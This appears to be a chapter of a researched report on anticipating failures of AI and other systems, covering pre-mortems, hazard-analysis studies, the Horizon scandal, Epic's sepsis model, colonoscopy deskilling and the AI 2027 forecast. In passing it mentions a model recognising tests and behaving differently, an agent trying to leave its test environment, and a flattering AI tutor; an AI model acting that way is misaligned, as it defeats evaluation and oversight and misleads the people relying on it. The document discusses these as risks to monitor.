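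The teams were particularly bad at anticipating that something would not happen. Besides the omitted antibiotics, the radiotherapy team overlooked six delays, three problems with appointment times and two occasions when staff failed to take a required image. Gilmore and Rowbottom say their discussions concentrated on wrong actions, and suggest asking what ensures that each step takes place. Analysts using STPA already consider what would happen if a controller failed to act, so the method might catch more omissions, but these studies did not test it.

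In both radiotherapy studies, the incidents the teams missed were mostly minor, so a list that misses a third of incidents may still cover most of the danger. Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods, which should help, but few researchers do so. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that 49 of 62 studies used only one.

### What the pre-mortem experiments measured

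Advocates of the pre-mortem often cite a figure of 30 per cent, which comes from a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. As the online chapter *The premortem* points out, they found that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. Someone who would have listed ten reasons might list thirteen, but the extra three could be worthless, because the study did not measure whether the reasons were correct. It therefore does not support the claim Klein cited it for in a 2007 article, that people become 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for an outcome if they imagine that it has already happened.

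Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) studied confidence by asking 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five approaches. According to *The premortem*, imagining that the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students went on to think of solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group.

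This experiment did not test whether the plan would work, so it does not show that pre-mortems cure overconfidence. The students may have been right to lose confidence in a poor plan, or the exercise may have made them misjudge a good one.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) later gathered better evidence by checking people's ideas against a real case. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to small teams and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a torpedo with a fuse that would set it off near its target instead of on contact. Experts then scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced them.

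The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both. They were also better at finding the hard-to-predict risks that people had missed in the historical project the exercise was based on. This supports using a pre-mortem instead of ordinary brainstorming. But it is only one case, and the experiment did not show that teams who hold pre-mortems later have fewer failures.

### Tools that help AI developers imagine harms

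Researchers have built several tools to help AI product designers anticipate harms. One of them, AHA! (2023), uses a language model or paid online workers to write short stories about how an AI system's mistakes could affect different people. Its developers evaluated it by interviewing specialists in responsible AI. Those interviews can show whether the specialists found the stories useful, but not whether the tool helps designers find more harms.

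*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled study of a tool for people who build applications by writing instructions to a language model. The tool shows them news stories about related accidents and suggests possible uses of the application, the people affected and the harms they might suffer.

The 42 participants first spent up to ten minutes listing harms that an email summariser could cause. Then 14 used Farsight on a different application, 14 used a simpler version, and 14 used a document that combined existing guidance. Finally, everyone listed harms that an article summariser could cause, this time without help. On average, people listed 2.42 more harms than at the start if they had used Farsight, 3.00 more if they had used the simpler version, and slightly fewer if they had used the document.

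At the start, most participants asked how the summariser might malfunction. After using Farsight, many thought more about who would use the summariser and who else it could affect. One participant said he had moved from protecting the AI company to considering its users.

It is less clear that the additional harms were worth knowing about. The average ratings for likelihood and severity did not change significantly, and the raters barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The second test also took place in the same session as the first, so the study did not measure whether any change in people's thinking lasted.

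*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) studied teams instead of individuals. In ten workshops, 54 people discussed either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donated kidneys, with or without an AI assistant. The assisted teams produced 48 per cent more ideas about the chatbot, but this total includes benefits and ways to reduce harm. They listed 96 chatbot risks, compared with 80 for the unassisted teams. For the kidney system, they listed 46 risks, compared with 42. With so few workshops, one talkative team could explain a difference that small.

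The assistant mostly suggested risks that came from the model's own abilities. People thought of more risks that develop over a long time or affect a whole system, and these may be harder to correct after release. One participant admitted that the team became less critical of the assistant's suggestions when time was short.

The assistant also made people who discussed the chatbot less anxious about it and more willing to recommend it, whereas the pre-mortem had made students less confident in a plan. Govers and colleagues present the assistant's effect as an improvement, but it could equally be a problem, since someone who has just listed the risks of an unsafe product should probably not feel better about it.

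### Whether the imagined harms happened

None of these tool studies followed real products to find out which predicted harms occurred, though some of their results can be mistaken for successful forecasts. RiskLens, for example, matches a new AI product with past incidents that could hold lessons for it. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) report that it beat a simpler method in 86.2 per cent of comparisons, and in 85.3 per cent when they tried it on products from the following twenty months.

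However, a language model judged most of these comparisons by choosing the more useful set of past incidents. Its preference held in the test on later products, but nobody checked whether those products went on to cause similar harm.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) compares the risks that developers describe when they publish models on Hugging Face with those that researchers describe and those recorded in real incidents. Developers mostly wrote about technical problems such as bias and safety, while researchers wrote more about effects on society. Both groups paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, even though misinformation and malicious use made up the largest share of incidents. These harms depend on how people choose to use a model, which its developer cannot learn from testing the model alone.

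*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had reported to American investors. In 55 per cent of cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk. Companies had disclosed the relevant type for 67 per cent of system failures but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. The study counted disclosure generously, since a general warning about a company's AI could qualify. These figures do not measure foresight, because the law requires companies to report risks that matter to investors, and a company may have foreseen a harm to other people without having a duty to mention it.

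The incident records are incomplete too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that people systematically under-report harms from AI. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, says the records favour sudden, newsworthy events over harms that are private or build up slowly. Rao and colleagues found that the social risks researchers emphasised accounted for fewer than 15 per cent of incidents. That could mean researchers worry too much about these risks, or that journalists rarely report them as incidents.

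For a better test, a developer could give its list of predicted failures to an independent body before release, and the body would keep it sealed. The developer would then record incidents, near misses and every time a safeguard stopped something, so that the team also got credit for failures it had helped to prevent. After a few years, the independent body could open the list and count what the team had missed. This would cost little compared with building a frontier model, although developers might resist creating a record that a court could use against them.

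### Incomplete lists, vivid stories and paperwork

*Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk-assessment methods for patient safety* describes a SWIFT study that found 102 risks. Its top 20 recommendations were judged to cover about 75 per cent of the total estimated risk. That total could hardly include risks that nobody had thought of, so an analysis like this can look complete when it is not.

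Software can strengthen this impression. In one analysis in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, all 156 possible unsafe actions had a linked hazard and a preventive rule. The paper acknowledges that the program guarantees this result, because it creates the 156 entries itself and writes a rule for each. In another test, the thoroughness of the analysis varied more than threefold depending on which company's language model performed it.

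The best answer to this criticism is to keep adding failures to the list. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four to theirs after studying the incidents. In a pilot described in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident-driven FMEA feedback loops*, a safety officer checked whether each report of a new problem revealed a failure missing from the department's list. This works well for small, frequent mistakes but is much less reassuring if the first incident could be a catastrophe.

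Another criticism is that a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people within a year. They asked another group about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although the earthquake flood can't be more likely, since it would also count as a flood in North America. The added detail made the event easier to imagine.

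"What if" analysis is prone to this mistake because a scenario has to be detailed enough to test. The hospital teams that Shebl and colleagues studied expected most of the failures they listed to recur at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams also rated the failures as more severe. These differences fit the criticism but do not prove it, because many mistakes go unreported and the teams were considering possible harm to a patient, while the staff had seen the actual outcomes.

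Teams can use a story to find a danger and estimate separately how likely that danger is. A scenario that needs four independent events, each with a one-in-five chance, will happen on average once in 625 times. But the same harm can usually happen in other ways. The hospital should therefore guard against losing track of patients by any route, not just the one someone described most memorably. Its morning comparison of referrals and appointments does this.

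The best-supported criticism of these exercises is that they produce paperwork that changes nothing. Rao and colleagues found about 64,000 model descriptions on Hugging Face with a section on risks, and 96 per cent of those sections were exact duplicates. Nearly 53,000 had left the template's request for details in place. Some duplication is natural because many people on the site publish modified copies of someone else's model, but users can't learn from a copied warning what the modification changed. Allmendinger and colleagues found that only 1 per cent of incidents led a company to revise its disclosures in a way specific to the incident.

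Defenders reply that the discussion itself makes people more alert. Potts and colleagues think this may improve safety as much as the list does, and nearly all of their participants wanted more time. That is plausible, but people can enjoy a workshop and then work as they did before. A more convincing answer, from a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), is that impact assessments need a body that can compel developers to act on them.

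An overseer can check for this by asking what the developer changed because of the analysis and looking at the change in the working system. If the developer cannot point to any change, even a short workshop was probably a waste of time. The exercise can be worth doing even if it misses some problems. Gilmore and Rowbottom's analysis took about 30 hours of staff time for a service that treats some 350 patients a year, so preventing one serious mistake would easily justify that time.

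## Why do some failures appear only years after deployment?

Even a failure that a team foresaw can take years to appear, because tests before release show only how a system behaves under test conditions. Some faults need a rare combination of events to set them off. Others do harm only after the world has changed, many small effects have added up, or people have changed their habits because of the system. Sometimes the harm begins on the first day and nobody recognises it. More testing helps with rare triggers, up to a point, but does very little about the other four causes of delay.

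### The arithmetic of rare triggers

Suppose a fault in an AI assistant appears once in every billion uses, and people use the assistant a million times a day. The fault will appear on average once in 1,000 days, or a little under three years. It has about a 31 per cent chance of appearing in the first year, and about a 37 per cent chance of still not having appeared after 1,000 days.

If a fault appears in one test in a billion on average, a developer who runs 10,000 tests before release has about a one in 100,000 chance of seeing it.

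A clean set of tests puts a limit on how common failures can be. The hospital's rule of dividing three by the number of tests comes from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 10,000 clean tests, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the system fails fewer than three times in 10,000 uses. But at a million uses a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 300 failures every day. Bringing the limit down to one in a billion would take three billion clean tests, which equals more than eight years of public use.

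Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software in 1993. The usual target was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight, and they showed that nobody could confirm such a figure by testing.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of the same 50 questions provide much less evidence than 10,000 different questions. Real use can also differ from the tests because an attacker who discovers the trigger can deliberately use it a thousand times in an afternoon, even if ordinary users would rarely encounter it.

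Testers can do much better by deliberately looking for what triggers failures. In 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to switch the electrical power on their Boeing 787s off and on again at regular intervals. Boeing had found in the laboratory that the units controlling the generators could all shut down at once after 248 days of continuous power. The cause was probably a counter of hundredths of a second, which would reach the limit of a common number format after that time. The aircraft had carried passengers since 2011. Thousands more ordinary test flights would not have revealed the fault, but a tester who wondered what would happen if the power stayed on could have checked on the ground.

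If a directed search makes the trigger 100,000 times more common in the tests than in ordinary use, 10,000 tests have a 63 per cent chance of finding a one-in-a-billion fault. Such a search works only if somebody has a good idea of where to look, and if the model does not recognise the test and behave differently.

### Why more tests do not help with the rest

Some failures appear late because tests use data from the past, and the world changes after deployment. A bank can test a fraud detector on a million of last year's payments and learn precisely how well it would have done last year. If criminals then change their methods, testing the detector on more of last year's payments won't show how well it catches the new fraud.

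Separate tests can miss harm that accumulates. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered passenger service in May 1952, and two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954. Pressure changes during each flight had stretched the cabin slightly, and tiny cracks had grown. Investigators put a whole Comet into a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the cabin burst, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Testing 3,000 new aircraft for one flight each would have found nothing. De Havilland had tested a section of cabin for fatigue, but had first exposed it to unusually high pressure, which made it last longer than the cabins that passengers flew in.

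An AI program could give slightly worse advice to one group of job applicants. One poor suggestion does an applicant little harm, but someone who receives hundreds of them over ten years may end up in a much worse career. An evaluator could find the difference only by following the same people over time or by adding up results for whole groups.

Some failures appear only after people have adapted to a system, and participants in a short trial still have their old habits. A driver who tries an automated car for a day watches the road closely. After two years without an incident, the same driver may be reading messages. Testing ten times as many drivers for a day would not show the developer how any of them would behave later.

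Testers may also miss a failure because their tests don't measure the harm it causes. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues showed this with an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted the cost of a patient's care about equally well for Black and white patients. But hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm ranked Black patients as less in need. More tests of its cost predictions would not have revealed this problem. If the algorithm had ranked patients by illness, Black patients' share of those who automatically qualified for extra help would have risen from about 18 to 47 per cent.

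### The Post Office's Horizon system

Horizon was accounting software with no AI, but it shows how long people can overlook a harm that is already happening. The British Post Office began installing it across its branches in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for any money missing from their accounts. Horizon sometimes showed a shortfall when no money was missing.

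In 1998, before the national rollout, engineers reviewing the Post Office's Horizon system at its developer, ICL Pathway, owned by Fujitsu, criticised the code for branch accounts so severely that they raised the question of a rewrite. In 2000 a sub-postmaster in Wales, Alan Bates, began reporting discrepancies he couldn't explain. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in May 2009, and investigators hired by the Post Office reported in 2013 that defects had affected dozens of branches. The High Court ruled only in December 2019 that the original Horizon was not remotely robust and that its faults could create false shortfalls. By then courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting or fraud, mostly in cases the Post Office had brought itself.

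Several things made the software's errors look like wrongdoing by the sub-postmasters. Many of them paid the supposed shortfall out of their own savings, so the accounts balanced again and the error left no obvious trace. Some said the helpline had told them nobody else was having trouble. From 2000, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and that evidence was in Fujitsu's records of known errors.

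The rarity of the faults helped make the Post Office's explanation seem plausible. If one monthly account in 10,000 contained a false shortfall, a network of 12,000 branches would have about 14 a year, scattered across the country. Each victim would probably know nobody else with the same problem, and her manager could truthfully say that the system worked for almost everyone. The cases would look related only to someone who collected them and considered the software a possible cause.

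### A sepsis model that did worse than claimed

Epic, whose software manages patient records in many American hospitals, also sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by the time independent researchers published a large test of it. At one of them, the University of Michigan's hospital, the model was scoring patients by December 2018.

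In April 2020 the hospital switched off the model's alerts because COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising too many false alarms. This was a clear warning that the model's accuracy depended on that mix. In June 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published a study of 38,455 pre-pandemic stays at the same hospital, which showed that the model had performed poorly then too.

Wong and colleagues measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Random guessing would be right half the time. Epic had told hospitals to expect 76 to 83 per cent, but Wong and colleagues found 63 per cent. At the alert level they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised an alert in 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic objected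 that hospitals are supposed to adjust the model to their own patients before relying on it, and later released a revised version.

The model seems to have relied partly on signs that a doctor was already worried, which may explain part of the gap. This would make it look accurate in old records but give little help to a doctor who had not yet noticed anything. In a 2024 study, also from Michigan, Kamran and colleagues counted only the scores the model had given before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test that doctors use when they already suspect a serious infection. The model's success rate fell to 53 per cent.

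The hospitals could have discovered most of this much sooner, because they had the scores and knew which patients had developed sepsis. They found out late because they trusted the supplier's figures instead of comparing the scores with what happened to the patients.

### The endoscopists in Poland

Late in 2021, four Polish centres began using AI in colonoscopies, examinations in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors still did some examinations without it, and Budzyń and colleagues (2025) used these to study whether working with AI had changed the doctors' own performance.

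*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports a study of 1,443 examinations done without AI by 19 experienced doctors, 795 in the three months before AI was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Any resulting cancers would take years to appear, and a patient would have no way to connect hers to the AI because her doctor had not used it in her examination.

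An earlier experiment suggested how this could happen. In 2022, Troya and colleagues reported that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI's marker may search less thoroughly when none appears.

But the Polish study cannot establish that AI caused the fall, because the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random. The two periods fell in different seasons, the patients may have differed between them, and detection may have been declining anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the result an early signal and reports finding no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills this way.

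A later Norwegian trial did not find this loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 per cent after it was taken away, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI but did not clearly keep the improvement without it.

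The two studies tested slightly different situations, since the Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. The results also differ less than their headlines imply. The Polish data are consistent with a fall of 11 to 47 per cent in the odds of finding a growth, and the Norwegian data on experienced doctors with anything from a fall of 24 per cent to a rise of 12 per cent, so a fall of between 11 and 24 per cent would fit both. The comparison is rough, because the Norwegian trial relied on doctors' estimates of size instead of laboratory results, and neither study used random assignment. The evidence justifies checking how doctors perform without AI, but not withdrawing the AI.

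| Case | In use from | Early warning | Recognition | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1999 | 1998, developer's internal review | December 2019, High Court ruling | The Post Office blamed the people who reported the harm |
| Sepsis model at Michigan | By December 2018 | April 2020, hospital switches off alerts | June 2021, independent study | Hospitals relied on the supplier's figures |
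| AI in Polish colonoscopy | Late 2021 | 2022, study of eye movements | August 2025, still disputed | Nobody routinely measured unaided performance |

In all three cases, somebody had the records needed to reveal the problem long before anyone used them properly. Anticipating such failures therefore depends partly on deciding, before release, which records to compare and when.

### Scenarios that reach further ahead

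A "what if" session usually examines a system as its designers plan to install it. Over ten years the system, its users and its surroundings will all change, and no single forecast is likely to get every change right. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell, led by Pierre Wack, responded to this problem by describing several possible futures. In one, oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices rose steeply, which happened in October 1973. Shell's managers had at least considered what they would do, though it is hard to show how much this helped the company.

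In an invented example, a school district plans to give every pupil an AI tutor. The planners choose two important uncertainties, such as whether children will let the tutor write their essays and whether the supplier will still offer the same product in five years. Combining these gives four possible futures. In the best, children write for themselves and the tutor stays the same. In the worst, they depend on the tutor and the supplier replaces it with a cheaper version that praises everything. The planners then look for measures that would be useful in all four, such as having every pupil write an essay without help each year.

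They can also *work back from a harm*. Suppose that in 2036 many school-leavers cannot write a long argument on their own. For that to happen, teachers in 2033 must have stopped setting unaided essays, perhaps because the assisted ones were so good. They would have stopped only if marks in 2029 had looked better than ever. So the first visible sign would be rising marks, which a headteacher would normally welcome. The planners would probably have missed this if they had started from the tutor's possible malfunctions, because the tutor never malfunctions here.

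Each story should yield a measurable *warning sign*. Here it could be the gap between a pupil's marks with and without help, and the district might agree to restrict the tutor if the average gap grows by more than a tenth in two years. James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a similar method for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions that would ruin the plan if they proved false, and choose an observable signpost for each one.

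*Dated re-reviews* keep the exercise from being forgotten. The district could approve the tutor for three years, after which the approval lapses unless someone has compared the essays and presented the results. A fixed date matters because when harm builds slowly, there is rarely a particular day when anyone feels obliged to act. The hospital with the booking agent also needs a fixed date for its yearly comparison of late diagnoses.

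Long-range scenarios can also mislead. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through several possible futures, they judged each so likely that their probabilities added up to well over 100 per cent. It is therefore safer to use long-range scenarios to decide what to measure than to estimate probabilities.

### AI 2027 as a test of a detailed scenario

Few scenarios contain enough dates and numbers for anyone to check them. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, is an exception. They wrote it one period at a time, then threw the draft away and did it again. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research until they far surpass people. It has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race.

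*AI 2027* is named for the year that Scott Alexander and his co-authors considered the single most likely for the events it describes, though they thought it more likely than not that the events would come later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five of the futures he considered would be slower.

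In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with actual events and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 would stretch to about 32, moving the start of the scenario's most dramatic year to late 2027. In July they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

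Individual results varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the best score on a well-known programming test rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Most of the descriptive predictions were correct, including that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but bungle ordinary tasks. An exception was OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months over its rivals; Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real gap between the top American companies at two months or less.

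The story was less successful at predicting failures. It predicted that by late 2025 AI products in real use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users provoked them. Lifland and Kokotajlo list a possible counterexample from 2025, when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They are unsure whether it counts, because users had partly prompted the behaviour.

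They also graded their own work, and the result depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating. This gave between 58 and 66 per cent. The individual predictions had a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Their reason is sensible and they published both sets of figures, but a grade from an outsider who had fixed the method in advance would have been more convincing.

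Their own expectations changed even more than the grades. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for human-level AI went from 2027 in January 2025 to 2028 the next month, and to the end of 2029 by August. In November 2026 the forecasts moved sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculate that if METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up was under 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

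This estimate is uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check the figure that changed the forecasters' minds.

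Even so, the episode is useful to anyone planning with scenarios. In February, AI's contribution to research was among the measures that trailed the scenario, but by November it may have been ahead. A government that had relaxed in February because progress was slower than in the scenario would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The scenario's timing was poor, but it was fairly useful for deciding what to watch because it described in advance what faster progress would look like. Its most important claims, about what very capable systems would do, have not yet been tested.

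### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that planning cannot remove. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Horizon illustrates the later stage, since the Post Office was still using a version of it in 2025, more than five years after the High Court's ruling.

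The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for general-purpose AI. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is more severe for AI than for most of Collingridge's examples because AI systems change faster than evidence about them arrives. The Polish colonoscopy study, for example, appeared more than three years after the examinations it analysed, and by then hospitals could buy newer software.

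However, the dilemma is sometimes an excuse. It depends on people lacking knowledge at the start, but in some cases somebody already knew enough to investigate and the people in control did not act. Horizon's developer had a damning review of the code before the national rollout. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust damaged workers' lungs, a century before Britain banned the last common type of asbestos.

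When the knowledge really is missing, Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily, even if another option looks slightly better on paper. For AI, this suggests releasing systems in stages, keeping deployments reversible and monitoring systems in use.

### Staged release and reversibility

In a *staged release*, a developer gives a system to a few users, waits, and then extends access. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November and looking for misuse between releases. It reported no strong evidence of misuse, which was reassuring about crude and immediate abuse, but nine months is too short to reveal harms that build up over years.

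A small first stage is also poor at finding rare faults. If 1 per cent of the users in the earlier example receive the assistant first, they will use it 10,000 times a day. A fault that occurs once in a million uses would take about 100 days to appear, and the one-in-a-billion fault would take about 270 years. The main benefit of a small stage is that any fault that does appear harms fewer people.

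A staged rollout is much more informative if the order is random. Suppose 40 hospitals want an AI for colonoscopy and a lottery decides which ten receive it each year. Researchers could compare doctors' unaided detection rates at hospitals with the AI and hospitals still waiting for it, at the same time of year. This would remove most of the doubts about the Polish study. The hospitals that wait longest would lose some benefit if the AI is good, but suppliers can rarely install a system everywhere at once.

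*Reversibility* means being able to go back to working without an AI system. Keeping a model's weights private lets a company switch the model off, but the people who used to do the work must still be able to do it. If doctors had lost their skills, removing the AI would leave patients worse off than before it arrived. Pedersen and colleagues' results are encouraging on this point. An organisation can preserve reversibility by having staff do some of the work unaided every month and by keeping its records in a form that another system can read.

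To keep a deployment reversible, an organisation has to pay for skills and staff that it hopes not to need, and a competitor that does not do this will have lower costs. It makes sense to spend most on reversibility where a slow failure could hurt many people, and to accept more dependence on a tool that only schedules meetings.

### Monitoring in use

Monitoring has to match the way a system might fail. For *rare triggers*, the operator needs combined logs of near misses from every site, since no single site will have enough of them. For a *changing world*, the operator can compare this month's cases with those in the original tests, as Michigan's hospital could have done when its patients changed. Detecting *accumulating harm* requires long-term totals for groups of people, and detecting *adaptation* requires regular measurements of how people perform without the system. To find *unrecognised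 harm*, somebody has to check a random sample of cases against evidence from outside the system's own records. Sub-postmasters needed someone to count the cash and search the software for errors, instead of comparing one Horizon report with another.

Slow changes are hard to detect in small samples. By the usual statistical formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 22 per cent requires about 800 examinations before the AI is introduced and 800 after. At the average rate in the Polish study, one doctor would need about five years to do 800 examinations without AI. She could not notice her own decline, and her hospital might not either, so hospitals have to pool their results.

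Monitoring records can also be misleading when a system works well. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and she never becomes seriously ill, the records may show a false alarm. An operator who tried to reduce false alarms would then weaken a model that was saving lives. One solution is to withhold the alert in a small random share of cases and compare outcomes, but that is hard to justify once doctors have good reason to think the alert helps.

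Monitoring has a more serious limitation when a failure could kill many people the first time it happens. Counting harms is useless in that case, so the operator has to watch for earlier signs, such as an agent trying and failing to leave its test environment. If the operator cannot name any such sign, monitoring is unlikely to give a warning in time, and the developer should keep the ability to withdraw the system.

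## Who should do the anticipating?

Someone has to imagine a failure before anyone can watch for its early signs. One common view is that a system's maker should do this, because it knows the system best. Others would give the job to outsiders, who have no product to protect, or to the people the system affects, who will be harmed if it fails.

Each view is partly right, because preventing a failure takes several things that are seldom found in one person or group. Somebody has to know the system or its surroundings well, think of a way it could go wrong, be willing to say so, and have the power to change something. The table compares seven candidates.

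| Candidate | What they know | What they gain or lose by speaking | What they can imagine | Whether they can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | How they trained and tested the system | A warning may delay their own product | Technical faults, less often what strangers will do with the system | They can change or withdraw it |
| Internal reviewers | Much of what the developers know, across several projects | Credit if the board welcomes warnings, a damaged career if it doesn't | Weak procedures as well as faulty models | Only as far as the company lets them |
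| External evaluators | What the developer shows them, and what went wrong elsewhere | A reputation for finding faults, but perhaps no second invitation | Deliberate misuse, and failures they have seen before | They can publish if their contract allows it |
| Organisations that deploy the system | Their own staff, customers and other software | They avoid a costly failure but may lose expected savings | Breakdowns between the system and everything around it | They can restrict or stop their own use |
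| Affected people | How the system's decisions change their lives | Protection from harm, though they may lose a useful service | Harms that no log records | They can complain or sue, usually afterwards |
| Regulators | Past accidents, and reports from many companies | Blame for needless delays, little credit for disasters that never happen | Failures that resemble those in other industries | They can compel changes where the law allows |
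| Insurers and forecasters | Past claims and long-term trends | Insurers lose money and forecasters lose standing if they are wrong | How often familiar things happen | Insurers can raise prices or refuse cover; forecasters can only publish |

Money and legal powers can make up for some of these weaknesses. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine systems of auditing in high-risk industries, including aviation and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Governments tended to do more of the checking themselves where the risks were uncertain, accidents could hurt outsiders and the evidence was sensitive. The paper recommends that public bodies carry out the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and supervise private firms that do much of the rest. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for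 this. The study did not measure which arrangements prevented the most accidents, but it suggests that how much a regulator knows about AI depends partly on how much funding it is given.

Insurers have an unusually direct reason to estimate risks accurately, because they pay when they underestimate one. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in Connecticut in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. Boilers exploded often enough for its inspectors to learn what to look for, but no insurer has a history of claims for the worst things a frontier model might do. Insurers can also refuse to cover a risk they cannot estimate. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, which would protect the insurers without making anyone safer.

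### Who is exposed and who is responsible

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts who was most vulnerable to each of 24 AI risks and who was most responsible for addressing it. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts typically rated users and other affected people 4 or 5 for vulnerability but only 2 or 3 for responsibility. They gave general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies 4 or 5 for responsibility. One expert argued that affected people lack the leverage to reduce a risk, so holding them responsible would misplace the blame.

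This gap is normal in other industries. Airline passengers, for example, do not design aircraft. Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation closes the gap with compulsory standards, enforcement and liability, which are new or missing for AI.

The ratings are a good argument for making developers and governments anticipate problems, but they do not show that these groups are best at foreseeing harm. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility by who ought to address a risk, who has the skills and resources to do so, and who helps to cause it. A group could score highly on all three and still overlook the danger. The panel also consisted of AI experts, and ordinary users might have divided the responsibility differently.

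### What different groups imagine

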